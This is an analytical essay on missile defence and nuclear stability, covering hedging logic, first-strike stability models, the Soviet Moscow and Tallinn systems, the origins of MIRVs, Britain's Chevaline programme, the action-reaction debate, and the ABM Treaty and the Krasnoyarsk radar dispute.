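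A government can think that a rival's defence will almost certainly fail and still have good reason to spend money against it. Suppose it sees a 5 percent chance that the defence will work, values the resulting loss at $2 trillion, and could buy an effective hedge for $60 billion. The expected loss is 5 percent of $2 trillion, or $100 billion, so the hedge is worth buying. It would be worth buying at any chance of success above 3 percent.

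The rule is easy to abuse because nobody can reliably price the loss of a nuclear deterrent, and a large enough L justifies hedging against almost anything. The rule also assumes the hedge would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, its expected benefit in the example would fall to $50 billion, which is less than the hedge costs.

A government deciding whether to hedge should also count the harm from the other side's reaction. Jervis argued that when a state responds quickly to a rival's arms, the lost benefits of cooperation and the greater risk of needless arms races and wars harm it more than the price of the weapons. If this harm were valued at $50 billion, the total cost in the example would be $110 billion and the government would do better to wait.

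### Offensive uses of the same technology

Some parts of a missile defence could be useful for attack even if the defence failed at its main task. In the clearest case, an interceptor that cannot find a warhead among decoys may still be able to hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path and usually has no decoys. In February 2008 a US Navy cruiser destroyed a failing American satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor.

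This matters to nuclear planners because they rely on satellites to detect launches and to communicate with their forces. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* lists the overlap between missile defence and anti-satellite technology among the problems the United States and China need to address. Soviet fears about SDI also included weapons that might strike the ground from orbit.

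A defence can also be part of a wider plan that includes attack. Lamb and Grego note that the Golden Dome order calls for better ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch. American officials may have in mind a North Korean missile that is about to be launched, but a Russian or Chinese planner could see the same capability as preparation for a first strike. Such a strike would leave fewer missiles for the interceptors to stop, as in the ragged retaliation example.

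This concern is justified only if the technology is good enough for the other task and adds to what the attacker can already do. A country that already has effective anti-satellite weapons gains less from interceptors that can also hit satellites. If a rival would face the same threat without the defence, cancelling it would not make the rival much safer.

### The attempt as evidence of intentions

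A rival may also ask why anyone would pay so much for a defence. Governments often judge each other by asking such questions. Jervis recounts that in January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and he asked about the extra weapons, "what then did she want them for?"

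The strength of such evidence depends on how likely a peaceful rival would be to build the same defence. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival wants to be able to strike first. It thinks a rival with this aim would build a defence 90 percent of the time, and a peaceful rival 45 percent of the time. When construction starts, the government should raise its estimate from 20 to about 33 percent. If it thought both kinds of rival were equally likely to build, it should not change its estimate.

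An American defence against North Korea should therefore cause little suspicion in Moscow or Beijing, as long as they believe North Korea is the reason for it. Inconsistent American statements make this harder to believe. Panda notes that the Pentagon's 2019 review of missile defence relied on nuclear deterrence against Russian and Chinese missiles. But when President Trump presented the review, he said the goal was to destroy any missile launched at the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace".

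The state building the defence can also become suspicious of its rival. In 1949 the Senate asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson about countries that might feel threatened by the NATO treaty, and he replied with a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a government sure of its good intentions can treat a rival's protest as proof of guilt. A state that builds a defence may reason the same way when its rival objects, and may then decide it needs the defence even more.

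These inferences are often wrong. Jervis warned that states underestimate how much they threaten others and so are likely to mistake a rival's fear for aggression. A failed defence can therefore do political harm if it leads each side to think worse of the other.

### Models of first-strike stability

Critics of SDI made the ragged retaliation argument in public before analysts had measured the effect. In a 1986 debate published as *Star Wars*, John Pike said that if both countries had leaky defences, the one that struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Another speaker, Lionel Abel, could not see why this would matter if the two defences were equally good. But Pike was worried about the advantage of striking first, which both countries would have. The physicist George Chapline doubted that anyone had a rigorous argument that a leaky defence on one side was dangerous.

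Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at the research organisation RAND, helped to develop a more formal approach. In a 1960s study for the Pentagon, he had examined the value of defences. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls concluding that the Soviet Union could enlarge its attack to overwhelm any American system for limiting damage, and do so for less than the system would cost. This helped to shift American policy towards protecting the country's second strike.

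The RAND models instead measure how much a leader would gain by striking first. They compare how badly a country expects to fare if it strikes first with how badly it expects to fare if it waits and its opponent strikes. If the two outcomes are almost equally bad, a leader has little reason to hurry. The temptation to strike grows as striking first looks better relative to waiting.

In the earlier example, the attacker without a defence would be hit by 50 warheads if it struck first and 1,000 if it waited, a ratio of 1 to 20. With its interceptors, it would be hit by 12.5 or 962.5, a ratio of 1 to 77. No sane leader would accept 12 nuclear explosions to achieve an ordinary political goal. But a leader who believed that war was certain might compare the two outcomes and decide to strike first.

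Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied this method to the superpowers. They judged that first-strike stability was robust at the time, and that a nationwide defence by either side against the other's missiles would generally weaken it. They also thought some level of defence might handle accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and missiles from third countries without weakening stability. The first planned stage of SDI appeared to exceed that level.

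The models partly support the argument that imperfect defences can be dangerous. The danger depends on the size of the defence and on how many weapons would survive a first strike. The models also rely on assumptions, which nobody has been able to test, about how leaders weigh different kinds of damage.

In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that a world in which both superpowers had nearly perfect defences could be less secure than one in which both were vulnerable. Ten more warheads make no difference when each side can already deliver thousands, but if neither could deliver any, the first to get ten through would gain an enormous advantage. If Glaser was right, the arms race would continue even if defences succeeded, because each side would have to watch the other's research closely and respond to small improvements.

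### When a rival should save its money

A rival that is sure the defence will fail has no reason to prepare for its success. In the hedging rule, q is then zero, so no hedge is worth buying. Yet Russia has spent heavily to counter defences that many of its own analysts doubt, and this needs an explanation.

Jervis gives reasons why a secure nuclear power could remain calm. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, much of it to insure against very unlikely events. A country can counter a rival's expensive search for a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own second strike. If both sides rely on submarines that cannot find each other, neither has a military reason to match the other's missiles.

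One reason may be that governments are rarely certain about technology decades ahead. They may also worry that letting a rival build without responding could make them look weak to allies and opponents. Jervis, who reports this argument, was sceptical of it because a government can say publicly that extra weapons make no difference. But a leader who accepts the argument may respond to a defence whether or not it works.

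Planners may also exaggerate the threat to win funding. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex wants arms for their own sake. A missile designer has an interest in telling the government that an American defence could soon make the country's old missiles useless. The defence may then be an excuse for a weapon the designer wanted anyway.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser offers a way to separate these cases by asking whether building up arms is a state's best option for protecting its interests in the circumstances it faces. If it is, the state is responding rationally; otherwise the build-up is "suboptimal", and the cause may lie in the state's own politics or mistakes. Limiting the defence could remove the reason for a rational response, but a weapons bureau looking for money might cite another threat instead.

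### How defences might discourage a first strike

Supporters of missile defence argue that uncertainty can make an attacker more cautious, as the Heritage Foundation did for SDI in *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* (1987). Without a defence, Soviet planners could calculate almost exactly how many warheads they needed to destroy American missiles and command posts, but a defence would leave them unsure which targets would survive. They might destroy many missiles but miss the command posts that could direct the rest.

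The paper also uses worst-case planning to argue for defence. It predicts that cautious Soviet planners would assume American defences were better than they really were, and would therefore hold back in a crisis. This is plausible for a government that is considering starting a war. But the same planners might also fear that the United States was about to attack, and overrating its defences would make that fear worse.

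Even a small defence can complicate an attack on missile silos. Suppose a country has 100 silos and enough interceptors to protect 20 of them from one warhead each. If it keeps secret which 20 it will protect, an attacker that wants to be sure of destroying all 100 has to send an additional warhead to every silo, or 100 more warheads to overcome 20 interceptors. Defending cities brings no such advantage, because a country cannot choose to leave 80 out of 100 cities undefended.

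The Heritage paper cites figures for a much better defence than anyone has built. Analysts at the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington research organisation, concluded that if American defences stopped 90 percent of warheads, the Soviet Union would need 38,000 warheads to destroy 1,000 of the most important military sites. That is 38 per site, enough for about a 98 percent chance that at least one would get through. If the defence stopped half of the warheads, six per site would give the same chance, and if it stopped 10 percent, two would be more than enough. The number of extra warheads an attacker needs therefore falls quickly as the defence gets worse.

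A nationwide defence may discourage a rival from striking first by protecting some of the defender's missiles, but it also makes striking first less dangerous for the defender. Which effect is larger depends on what the interceptors protect and how vulnerable each side's weapons are. Kent and Thaler's results suggest that for the superpowers in 1990, the second, harmful effect was usually larger.

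In the RAND report *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) thought that under some conditions the United States could reach Reagan's goal without a period in which either side was strongly tempted to strike. A safe transition would be less likely if the defences were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos without protecting their own silos.

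### Does mutual vulnerability bring stability?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that favours stronger missile defences, rejects the idea that two countries are safest when both are vulnerable. Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, argues that this idea optimistically assumes no sensible government would risk nuclear retaliation for anything less than its own survival. A government that badly wants to regain lost territory might take that risk, or might threaten a limited nuclear attack to keep other countries out of the war.

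Payne also objects to labelling whole classes of weapons as stabilising or destabilising. The labels come from the Cold War contest between two superpowers, but the United States now faces several nuclear opponents with different aims. Some weapons labelled destabilising, including missile defences, may now help prevent a war.

Payne's argument is a good one against relying on vulnerability alone, but a defence can still endanger a rival's second strike. A leader who takes risks over territory may also fear losing his missiles in a surprise attack, and a defence that threatens his ability to retaliate could then make him more likely to fire early. The argument is strongest where the opponent has few weapons and the defence is plainly too small to affect anyone else.

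In *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, Ellis (2025) argues that American restraint in missile defence did not persuade China to limit its arsenal and may have encouraged China to expand it. She says the Chinese build-up is far too large to be a response to the modest American defence, and that China probably wants nuclear weapons to threaten its neighbours and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

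Ellis's evidence seriously weakens the claim that American defences alone explain China's build-up, but it does not show that a larger defence would have produced a smaller Chinese arsenal. She describes American vulnerability as deliberate, but the United States lacked the technology to end it, at least against Russia. American restraint was also incomplete, since in 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and it then deployed GMD.

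Ellis accepts that full protection is unrealistic, but she wants enough interceptors to make China or Russia doubt that a limited nuclear threat would work. Her argument assumes that a partial defence can change a rival's calculations, which critics of missile defence also believe. China might respond by giving up the threat, as Ellis hopes, or by planning a larger attack. A system that could stop a small coercive strike might also stop some of the missiles China had left after a first strike against it.

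Critics can reply that China is preparing for the defence the United States may have in 20 years, not the one it has now. That may be true, but it could explain a build-up of almost any size. It would help to look at the kinds of weapons China is buying. China could want more warheads for many reasons, but a weapon whose main advantage is avoiding interceptors is better evidence that defences influenced the decision.

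## What did the first missile defences do to the arms race, and what did the ABM Treaty change?

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a ring of nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. By 1966 American intelligence judged that a heavy attack would overwhelm it. Even so, the United States put several warheads on each of its newest missiles, partly to get past Soviet defences, and Britain spent about £1 billion redesigning its missiles for the same purpose. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers' defences small, but both kept adding warheads.

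### The Moscow system and the Tallinn line

Soviet engineers began building the Moscow system in 1962, and in November 1964 the army paraded its interceptor, which American analysts called Galosh. Richard Helms (1966), in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, reported that the system would probably do well against a limited attack by the ICBMs the United States then had, but could not cope with a very heavy attack or with submarine-launched missiles from certain directions. He was confident that American intelligence would notice the same system being built elsewhere, perhaps two or three years before it was ready.

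American analysts found more weaknesses as construction went on. In their joint estimate for 1967, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, the intelligence agencies expected 96 launchers, 16 at each of six sites about 83 kilometres from the centre of Moscow. Each launcher would take about 30 minutes to reload. The radars had no protection against nuclear explosions, and the agencies judged the system "subject to saturation and exhaustion". In 1966 the United States had more than 800 Minuteman ICBMs and another 650 Polaris missiles on submarines. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968) reports that the Soviet Union had cut the project back substantially by October 1968. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the Soviet Union originally planned 128 interceptors and built 64 launchers.

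Rear Admiral E. B. Fluckey, the head of US naval intelligence, thought the Moscow system might be meant to protect the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Soviet leaders would have only about ten minutes' warning of an American first strike. If the interceptors kept Moscow functioning for up to a day, the leaders would have time to assess the damage and order a second strike. On his reading, the 64 launchers might have been worth having even though they could not save the city.

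A second Soviet project worried American planners more. In July 1964 a satellite photographed new launch sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each, but no missiles or radars had arrived. Both sites lay under the routes that American bombers and ICBMs would take to the western Soviet Union, so the CIA could not tell from their location whether they were meant to stop bombers or missiles. It saw persuasive reasons to connect them with missile defence, but called any firm judgement premature. A year later the CIA (1965) thought the Soviet Union could have missile defences for 20 to 30 areas by 1975.

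By late 1966 the agencies disagreed about the purpose of the "Tallinn line". Helms believed it was an improved defence against fast, high-flying aircraft and the missiles they carried, though he could not rule out a role against ballistic missiles. The State Department and the Navy agreed with him. The Army, the Air Force and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was more likely to be a ballistic missile defence that could also shoot down aircraft.

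In 1967, the evidence came to favour Helms's view. In an early photograph, the Tallinn missile had appeared to have a cluster of boosters and no wings, which would suit an interceptor flying into space. CIA analysts now realised that a shadow had misled them and that the missile had wings, which are useful only in the atmosphere. They also found no buildings for storing nuclear warheads at any of the sites, and most analysts believed that an interceptor would need a nuclear warhead to destroy a missile.

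The armed services still disagreed. A CIA officer pointed out in an internal memo about their dissents that each agency's opinion tended to match its interests. The table draws on the 1967 estimate and on Manteuffel's account of the dispute.

| Agency | View of the Tallinn line in 1967 | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably not a missile defence, but possibly one later | Served both the Joint Chiefs, who wanted an American missile defence, and McNamara, who did not |
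| Army | Some missile defence ability at many sites, with room to grow | Would operate any American missile defence |
| Air Force | Probably built to defend wide areas against missiles | Had to get its own missiles through, and wanted the new Minuteman III |
| Navy | Negligible ability against missiles | Could fire from directions the line did not face |

The Air Force also had a respectable reason for caution, because its missiles might fail in a war if it wrongly dismissed the Tallinn line. But its position weakened every year, and by 1971 no agency objected to calling the weapon an air defence missile. The Soviet Union later exported it widely as the SA-5, and it never proved able to intercept ballistic missiles. Soviet designers may have started it to counter the B-70, a high-altitude American bomber that had long since been cancelled.

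The dispute mattered because there were so many launchers. The Soviet Union eventually built the Tallinn system at more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or roughly 1,800 to 3,000 launchers. Even a poor missile defence on that scale would have been a serious obstacle. Satellites could count the launchers but could not show how well the missiles and radars worked.

### How the United States came to build MIRVs

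MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The earlier Polaris A-3 also carried several warheads, but it scattered them around a single target. The United States deployed MIRVs on the Minuteman III in 1970 and on the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971.

Extra warheads were an obvious answer to missile defence. If Moscow had 100 interceptors, the United States could send 150 warheads and be sure at least 50 would get through. Decoys would have been cheaper, but nobody could be certain they would fool Soviet radars. Planners who did not know how well the defence would work therefore had a reason to prefer real warheads, which would also be useful if it worked badly.

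American planners began to worry about a Soviet missile defence before they had seen one. Buchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a secret history written at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a Pentagon committee that recommended a range of countermeasures in early 1958, including multiple warheads. In 1961 the president's science advisers complained that intelligence about the Soviet system was so poor that planners were using the American Nike-Zeus interceptor as a model of it. Planners were therefore assessing American missiles against an American defence, one that Congress and the Pentagon were being told an attacker could easily overwhelm.

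Targeting was the other main reason for MIRVs. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that the idea arose in 1961 and 1962, when planners found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. *The Origin of MIRV* uses his testimony to argue that targeting, not missile defence, drove the programme. It also quotes Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, who denied that MIRVs were a response to Galosh. He said Congress had been paying for MIRVs before anyone discovered Galosh.

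A government can prepare for a defence it only expects, so Laird's dates do not settle the matter. In 1969 testimony quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster gave a second reason, saying that the United States had to hedge against Galosh interceptors around a number of cities and that the Tallinn system still worried him.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, also had political reasons to support MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more missiles and an American missile defence, and he opposed both. MIRVs let him limit the number of missiles while covering more targets. They also helped him argue that missile defence was futile, because an attacker could overwhelm it with warheads. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built a missile defence, while the military simply wanted more warheads.

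Part of the Air Force resisted at first because the smaller warheads would be less powerful. Manteuffel argues that the discovery of the Tallinn sites changed military opinion and led to the decision in November 1964 to deploy MIRVs. Buchonnet dates the decision for Minuteman to mid-1964 and its formal approval to April 1965. The satellite photographs date from July 1964, so on his chronology the decision may have come first. MIRVs were already under discussion in 1962, so the idea clearly did not come from the Tallinn line, but the discovery may have helped to turn it into a funded programme and later to protect the programme's budget.

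Soviet defences affected other American programmes more directly. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) reported to the Pentagon that the United States was speeding up work on penetration aids, such as decoys, because Soviet city defences might otherwise stop a substantial part of an American attack. The National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that in the late 1960s the Air Force aimed over 100 Minuteman missiles, more than a tenth of the ICBM force, at Soviet missile defence sites.

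The Moscow system was too small to explain the number of warheads the United States went on to deploy. Each Poseidon missile could carry ten warheads and each submarine carried 16 missiles, so fewer than half the missiles on one submarine could carry more warheads than Moscow had interceptors (64). With Poseidon in service, the submarine fleet had more than 5,000 warheads. A force of that size would make sense as a response to Soviet missile defence only if the Tallinn line had been part of that defence, or if the Soviet Union had gone on to defend many other cities. It also made sense for covering a long list of military targets.

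Buchonnet concluded that either aim alone, penetrating defences or hitting more targets, would probably have led the United States to adopt MIRVs. If he was right, cancelling the Moscow system would not by itself have prevented MIRVs. It might have delayed them or reduced their number, but his history cannot show by how much.

The United States justified MIRVs partly as insurance for its own ability to retaliate, but they also threatened the Soviet Union's. Buchonnet listed "the enhancement of a first-strike capability" among their advantages, because more and better-aimed warheads could destroy more Soviet missiles on the ground. He thought MIRVs had probably contributed to the arms race, insofar as Soviet leaders saw them as a first-strike threat.

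MIRVs also make each missile a more valuable target. If a missile in a silo carries ten warheads, an attacker may be able to destroy all ten with one or two warheads of its own. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs, wrote in 1983 that the gap between the numbers of warheads and launchers was the main cause of instability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* quotes his conclusion that the only real solution was to try to eliminate multiple warheads.

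### McNamara's speech, Sentinel and Safeguard

In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara argued publicly against a large American missile defence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records his warning about the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy defence across the country, he said, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to expand its offensive forces until they cancelled out the American advantage.

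McNamara had already made the same case privately to President Lyndon Johnson. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he predicted that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react", and that this would leave the United States no safer from attack and no better protected if one came.

McNamara also used casualty estimates to explain why Moscow would have to respond to an American missile defence. If the United States spent $10 billion on a defence, the Soviet Union did nothing, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. He thought Soviet leaders could not accept this and would build weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans after an American first strike. The United States would then have to expand both its defence and its offensive forces. He expected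 both sides to keep building up in this way for two decades.

At the end of the speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin missile defence against China anyway, called Sentinel. The Joint Chiefs had been the main promoters of missile defence for years. McNamara tried to separate the thin system from the heavy one he had just argued against, and warned that a "mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons could push the country towards the heavy one.

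Some supporters of the decision did not expect Sentinel to work as a shield. Time's *The Missing Card* quotes a RAND expert who thought a perfect defence was impossible but called the decision a sound diplomatic move because it gave the United States a card to play. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, hoped the thin system would lead to negotiations that would save both countries from an arms race costing each of them $40 billion.

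A thin defence does not necessarily reassure a larger rival. Sentinel needed radars that could watch the approaches to the whole country, and the United States could have added interceptors later, so Soviet planners had to judge whether the defence would stay thin. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had warned the White House not to underestimate how much Soviet leaders felt "under the gun".

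Sentinel's successor, Safeguard, became fully operational at its North Dakota site in the autumn of 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut it down in February 1976. The site had 100 interceptors, and the Soviet Union had just begun to deploy its own MIRVs, so a small part of the Soviet force could have exhausted the site's interceptors.

### Britain and Chevaline

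The Moscow system was a much greater problem for Britain than for the United States. Britain had four Polaris submarines and could count on keeping one at sea. That submarine carried 16 missiles with three warheads each, a total of 48, which was fewer than the number of interceptors around Moscow. One interceptor might also have disabled more than one warhead, because the three from each missile flew towards the same target and were vulnerable to nuclear explosions near them in space.

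The United States could solve this problem by replacing Polaris with Poseidon and sending more warheads. Britain had too few missiles and warheads to exhaust the defence this way, so in 1970 it secretly began Chevaline, a programme to help its Polaris missiles get past the interceptors. Engineers hardened the warheads against nuclear explosions and reduced the number on each missile from three to two to make room for decoys.

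According to the Wilson Center's *The UK Strategic Nuclear Deterrent and the Chevaline Program*, Chevaline entered service in 1982 after long delays and large cost increases. Governments of both main parties had kept it secret for ten years. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, disclosed it to the House of Commons on 24 January 1980 and put the cost at about £1,000 million. A week later an MP asked how much the government had spent each year. Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, shows that Pym refused to answer, saying the figures would reveal the project's timetable.

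Chevaline cost as much as running Britain's whole Polaris force for about six years at the 1980 rate of £165 million a year. It also cost between a fifth and a quarter of the estimate for Trident, the entirely new system that was to replace Polaris. Lord Jenkins of Putney asked in the House of Lords whether the original estimate for Chevaline had been less than £450 million (Hansard, 1982). Inflation, which was high in the 1970s, would have caused part of any such increase, but secrecy made it difficult for Parliament to find out how much.

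Chevaline is stronger evidence than MIRVs that a missile defence can change a rival's forces. Its purpose was to get warheads past the Moscow interceptors, and this meant carrying a third fewer warheads on each missile. A wish to hit more targets therefore can't explain the choice.

Britain could have avoided this expense by leaving Polaris as it was and aiming at undefended cities, because the Moscow system covered only one area. But British governments believed that their deterrent needed to threaten Moscow. Because they kept Chevaline secret, Parliament could not debate whether threatening Moscow was worth £1 billion until most of the money had been spent.

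### Was there an action-reaction arms race?

McNamara's phrase became the standard account of the arms race. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked it in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), complaining that nobody had said clearly what the race was about. It could mean total spending, the number of missiles or warheads, or the warheads' explosive power or accuracy, and these do not always rise or fall together. The United States could, for example, have more warheads but less total explosive power.

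Wohlstetter also disputed the idea that the United States regularly exaggerated the Soviet threat and then overreacted. He looked at 51 predictions of future Soviet offensive forces that two defence secretaries had given to Congress. He found that after the brief "missile gap" scare around 1960, when Americans wrongly expected the Soviet Union to pull ahead in ICBMs, officials had tended to predict too few Soviet weapons. He also argued that the two countries were moving in different directions and so were not in a race. He called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology", since almost any Soviet or American decision could count as a reaction to something.

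Paul Warnke, who later ran the US arms control agency, was one of the theory's strongest defenders. Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes his warning that buying unnecessary weapons as bargaining chips would lead the Soviet Union to do the same and turn arms talks into "a spur to the arms race". In *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), readers objected that the Arms Control Association's account of Warnke's debate with Wohlstetter, published that year, had misstated Wohlstetter's views. They said he had not called American strategic spending insufficient.

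Wohlstetter's figures are a serious problem for the claim that American planners always overestimated the Soviet Union, but they concern Soviet offensive forces. In the dispute over Tallinn, a defensive system, the Army and Air Force did exaggerate. The United States may have underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build while some of its agencies overestimated how well Soviet interceptors would work. Wohlstetter's point about measurement also matters for MIRVs, because a count of missiles would miss most of the growth they caused.

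There is better evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet defences than that the Soviet Union reacted to American ones. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, discusses the "small civil war", a bitter Soviet argument in 1969 over which missiles to build. Participants mentioned missile defence but gave it no particular importance. By the end of the year they understood that it could do little against fairly simple decoys. Nixon had proposed Safeguard that year, and Soviet experts seem to have been unimpressed.

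This counts against a simple version of McNamara's prediction but does not fully test it, because he was talking about a heavy defence of the whole country, which the United States never built. By 1969 its plans had shrunk to guarding missile silos, which would not have saved many American cities from Soviet retaliation. Soviet leaders might have worried more about the $10 billion system.

Another critic, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), accepts that the two countries' programmes affected each other but argues that the United States was never the main cause of an action-reaction race. It points to cases in which the Soviet Union did nothing after an American build-up, or kept building when the United States held back. These cases show that reactions were not automatic, but a particular programme, such as Chevaline, could still have been influenced by the other side's defences.

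Historians mostly attribute MIRVs to several causes. York's *The Origins of MIRV* traces them to separate military requirements and technologies, including a way of placing several satellites in different orbits from one rocket. He thought the United States would still have had MIRVs by the early 1970s even if many of these projects had been cut. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2016), gives more weight to rivalry with the Soviet Union and to the military's wish to target Soviet weapons. In his view, laboratories and new technology help explain the timing, but not why the superpowers' arsenals grew past 10,000 warheads.

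The history of MIRVs after 1972 supports those who doubt that missile defence was their main cause. If penetrating defences had been the only reason for MIRVs, the ABM Treaty should have made them much easier to abandon, because it removed the prospect of a large Soviet defence. Yet Garwin recalled that the United States did not really consider giving them up, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1975, when it faced no large American defence either. A weapon may, however, outlast its original purpose because governments have already paid for it and armed forces have found other uses for it.

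### What the ABM Treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, and it entered into force that October. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting missile defences would end one dangerous competition and also reduce "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

In Article I, which contained the central ban, each country promised not to deploy a missile defence of its whole territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense" (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The second promise was meant to prevent breakout. Without it, a country could have obeyed the ban while preparing everything it needed to build a nationwide defence quickly.

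Article III at first allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one in North Dakota. The article also restricted the number and size of the radars at these sites.

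Article V banned designs that would have made the limits on sites almost meaningless. As quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, it forbade the countries to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, because a country could have used its 100 permitted launchers to fire several hundred interceptors. The Reagan administration later claimed that the article left more room for testing new technology than earlier governments had thought.

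Article VI addressed the kind of problem the Tallinn line had raised. Its first part banned the countries from giving air defence missiles and radars the ability to counter long-range ballistic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. The countries could keep their air defence networks, but secretly turning one into a missile defence would be a violation. Observers could not see every improvement to a radar or a missile, but they had a better chance of noticing tests against ballistic missile targets.

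The second part of Article VI limited early-warning radars, which are large radars that detect approaching missiles and could also guide a missile defence. The treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. There they could warn of an attack, but they were badly placed to guide interceptors deep inside the country and easier for an enemy to destroy.

Radars deserved this attention because they took longer to build than any other part of a defence. They were also the size of stadiums, so a country could not hide them, though it might produce interceptors in a factory without anyone noticing. If a rival needs four years to prepare its response and the radars take six years to build, it can safely wait until it sees construction start. If the radars already exist and the interceptors take only two years, the rival has to start preparing before it knows whether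 the defence is coming.

Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence, and they set up a joint commission to discuss complaints. Either could leave with six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

The treaty did little to reduce the number of offensive weapons. The U.S. State Department (1972) submitted it to President Nixon with the Interim Agreement, which temporarily limited long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on each missile. During the negotiations, the United States had suggested a ban on deploying MIRVs that would have let it keep producing and storing the ones it had already tested. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that it could catch up. Some observers suspected that neither government wanted a ban.

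The treaty may also have banned something neither country could build. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, an estimate from after the signing, called Soviet defences against missiles "negligible". American intelligence thought that by signing, the Soviet Union had in effect admitted it was much better at building missiles than at stopping them. The United States then closed its only permitted site, though the treaty did not require it to.

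Even so, a legal limit made future defences easier to predict, which technical failure alone did not. In the 1960s American planners had prepared for defences around dozens of Soviet cities, but most of those defences were never built. After 1972 they had less reason to plan for such a system, because the Soviet Union would have had to break or leave the treaty to build one, and American satellites would probably have seen the work. Britain also benefited, because the Moscow system could legally grow to no more than 100 launchers, so the designers of Chevaline knew roughly what they had to overcome.

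### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most serious test of compliance with the ABM Treaty came in the early 1980s, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the Soviet border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a significant violation of a central element of the treaty, because a radar in that position might help to guide a nationwide defence.

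The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But in an internal note of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Soviet leadership, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced into the country to cover missiles approaching from the north-east. The National Security Archive, an American research group, has published the note.

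The violation did not mean that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defence. In June 1986 the CIA concluded in a secret report that the radar would close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning system. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union had built it at a site the treaty did not allow to save money and be near transport links. American officials therefore had evidence of a fairly innocent explanation while their government publicly called the radar a threat to the treaty. They could still reasonably object, because a radar built for early warning might later have helped a missile defence.

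The dispute damaged other negotiations. At a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that Washington also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, privately admitted that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions, but the United States wanted it dismantled.

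In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the government would dismantle it, which would save the treaty and give Moscow the right to demand answers about the American radars in Greenland and England, which he accused the United States of modernising illegally.

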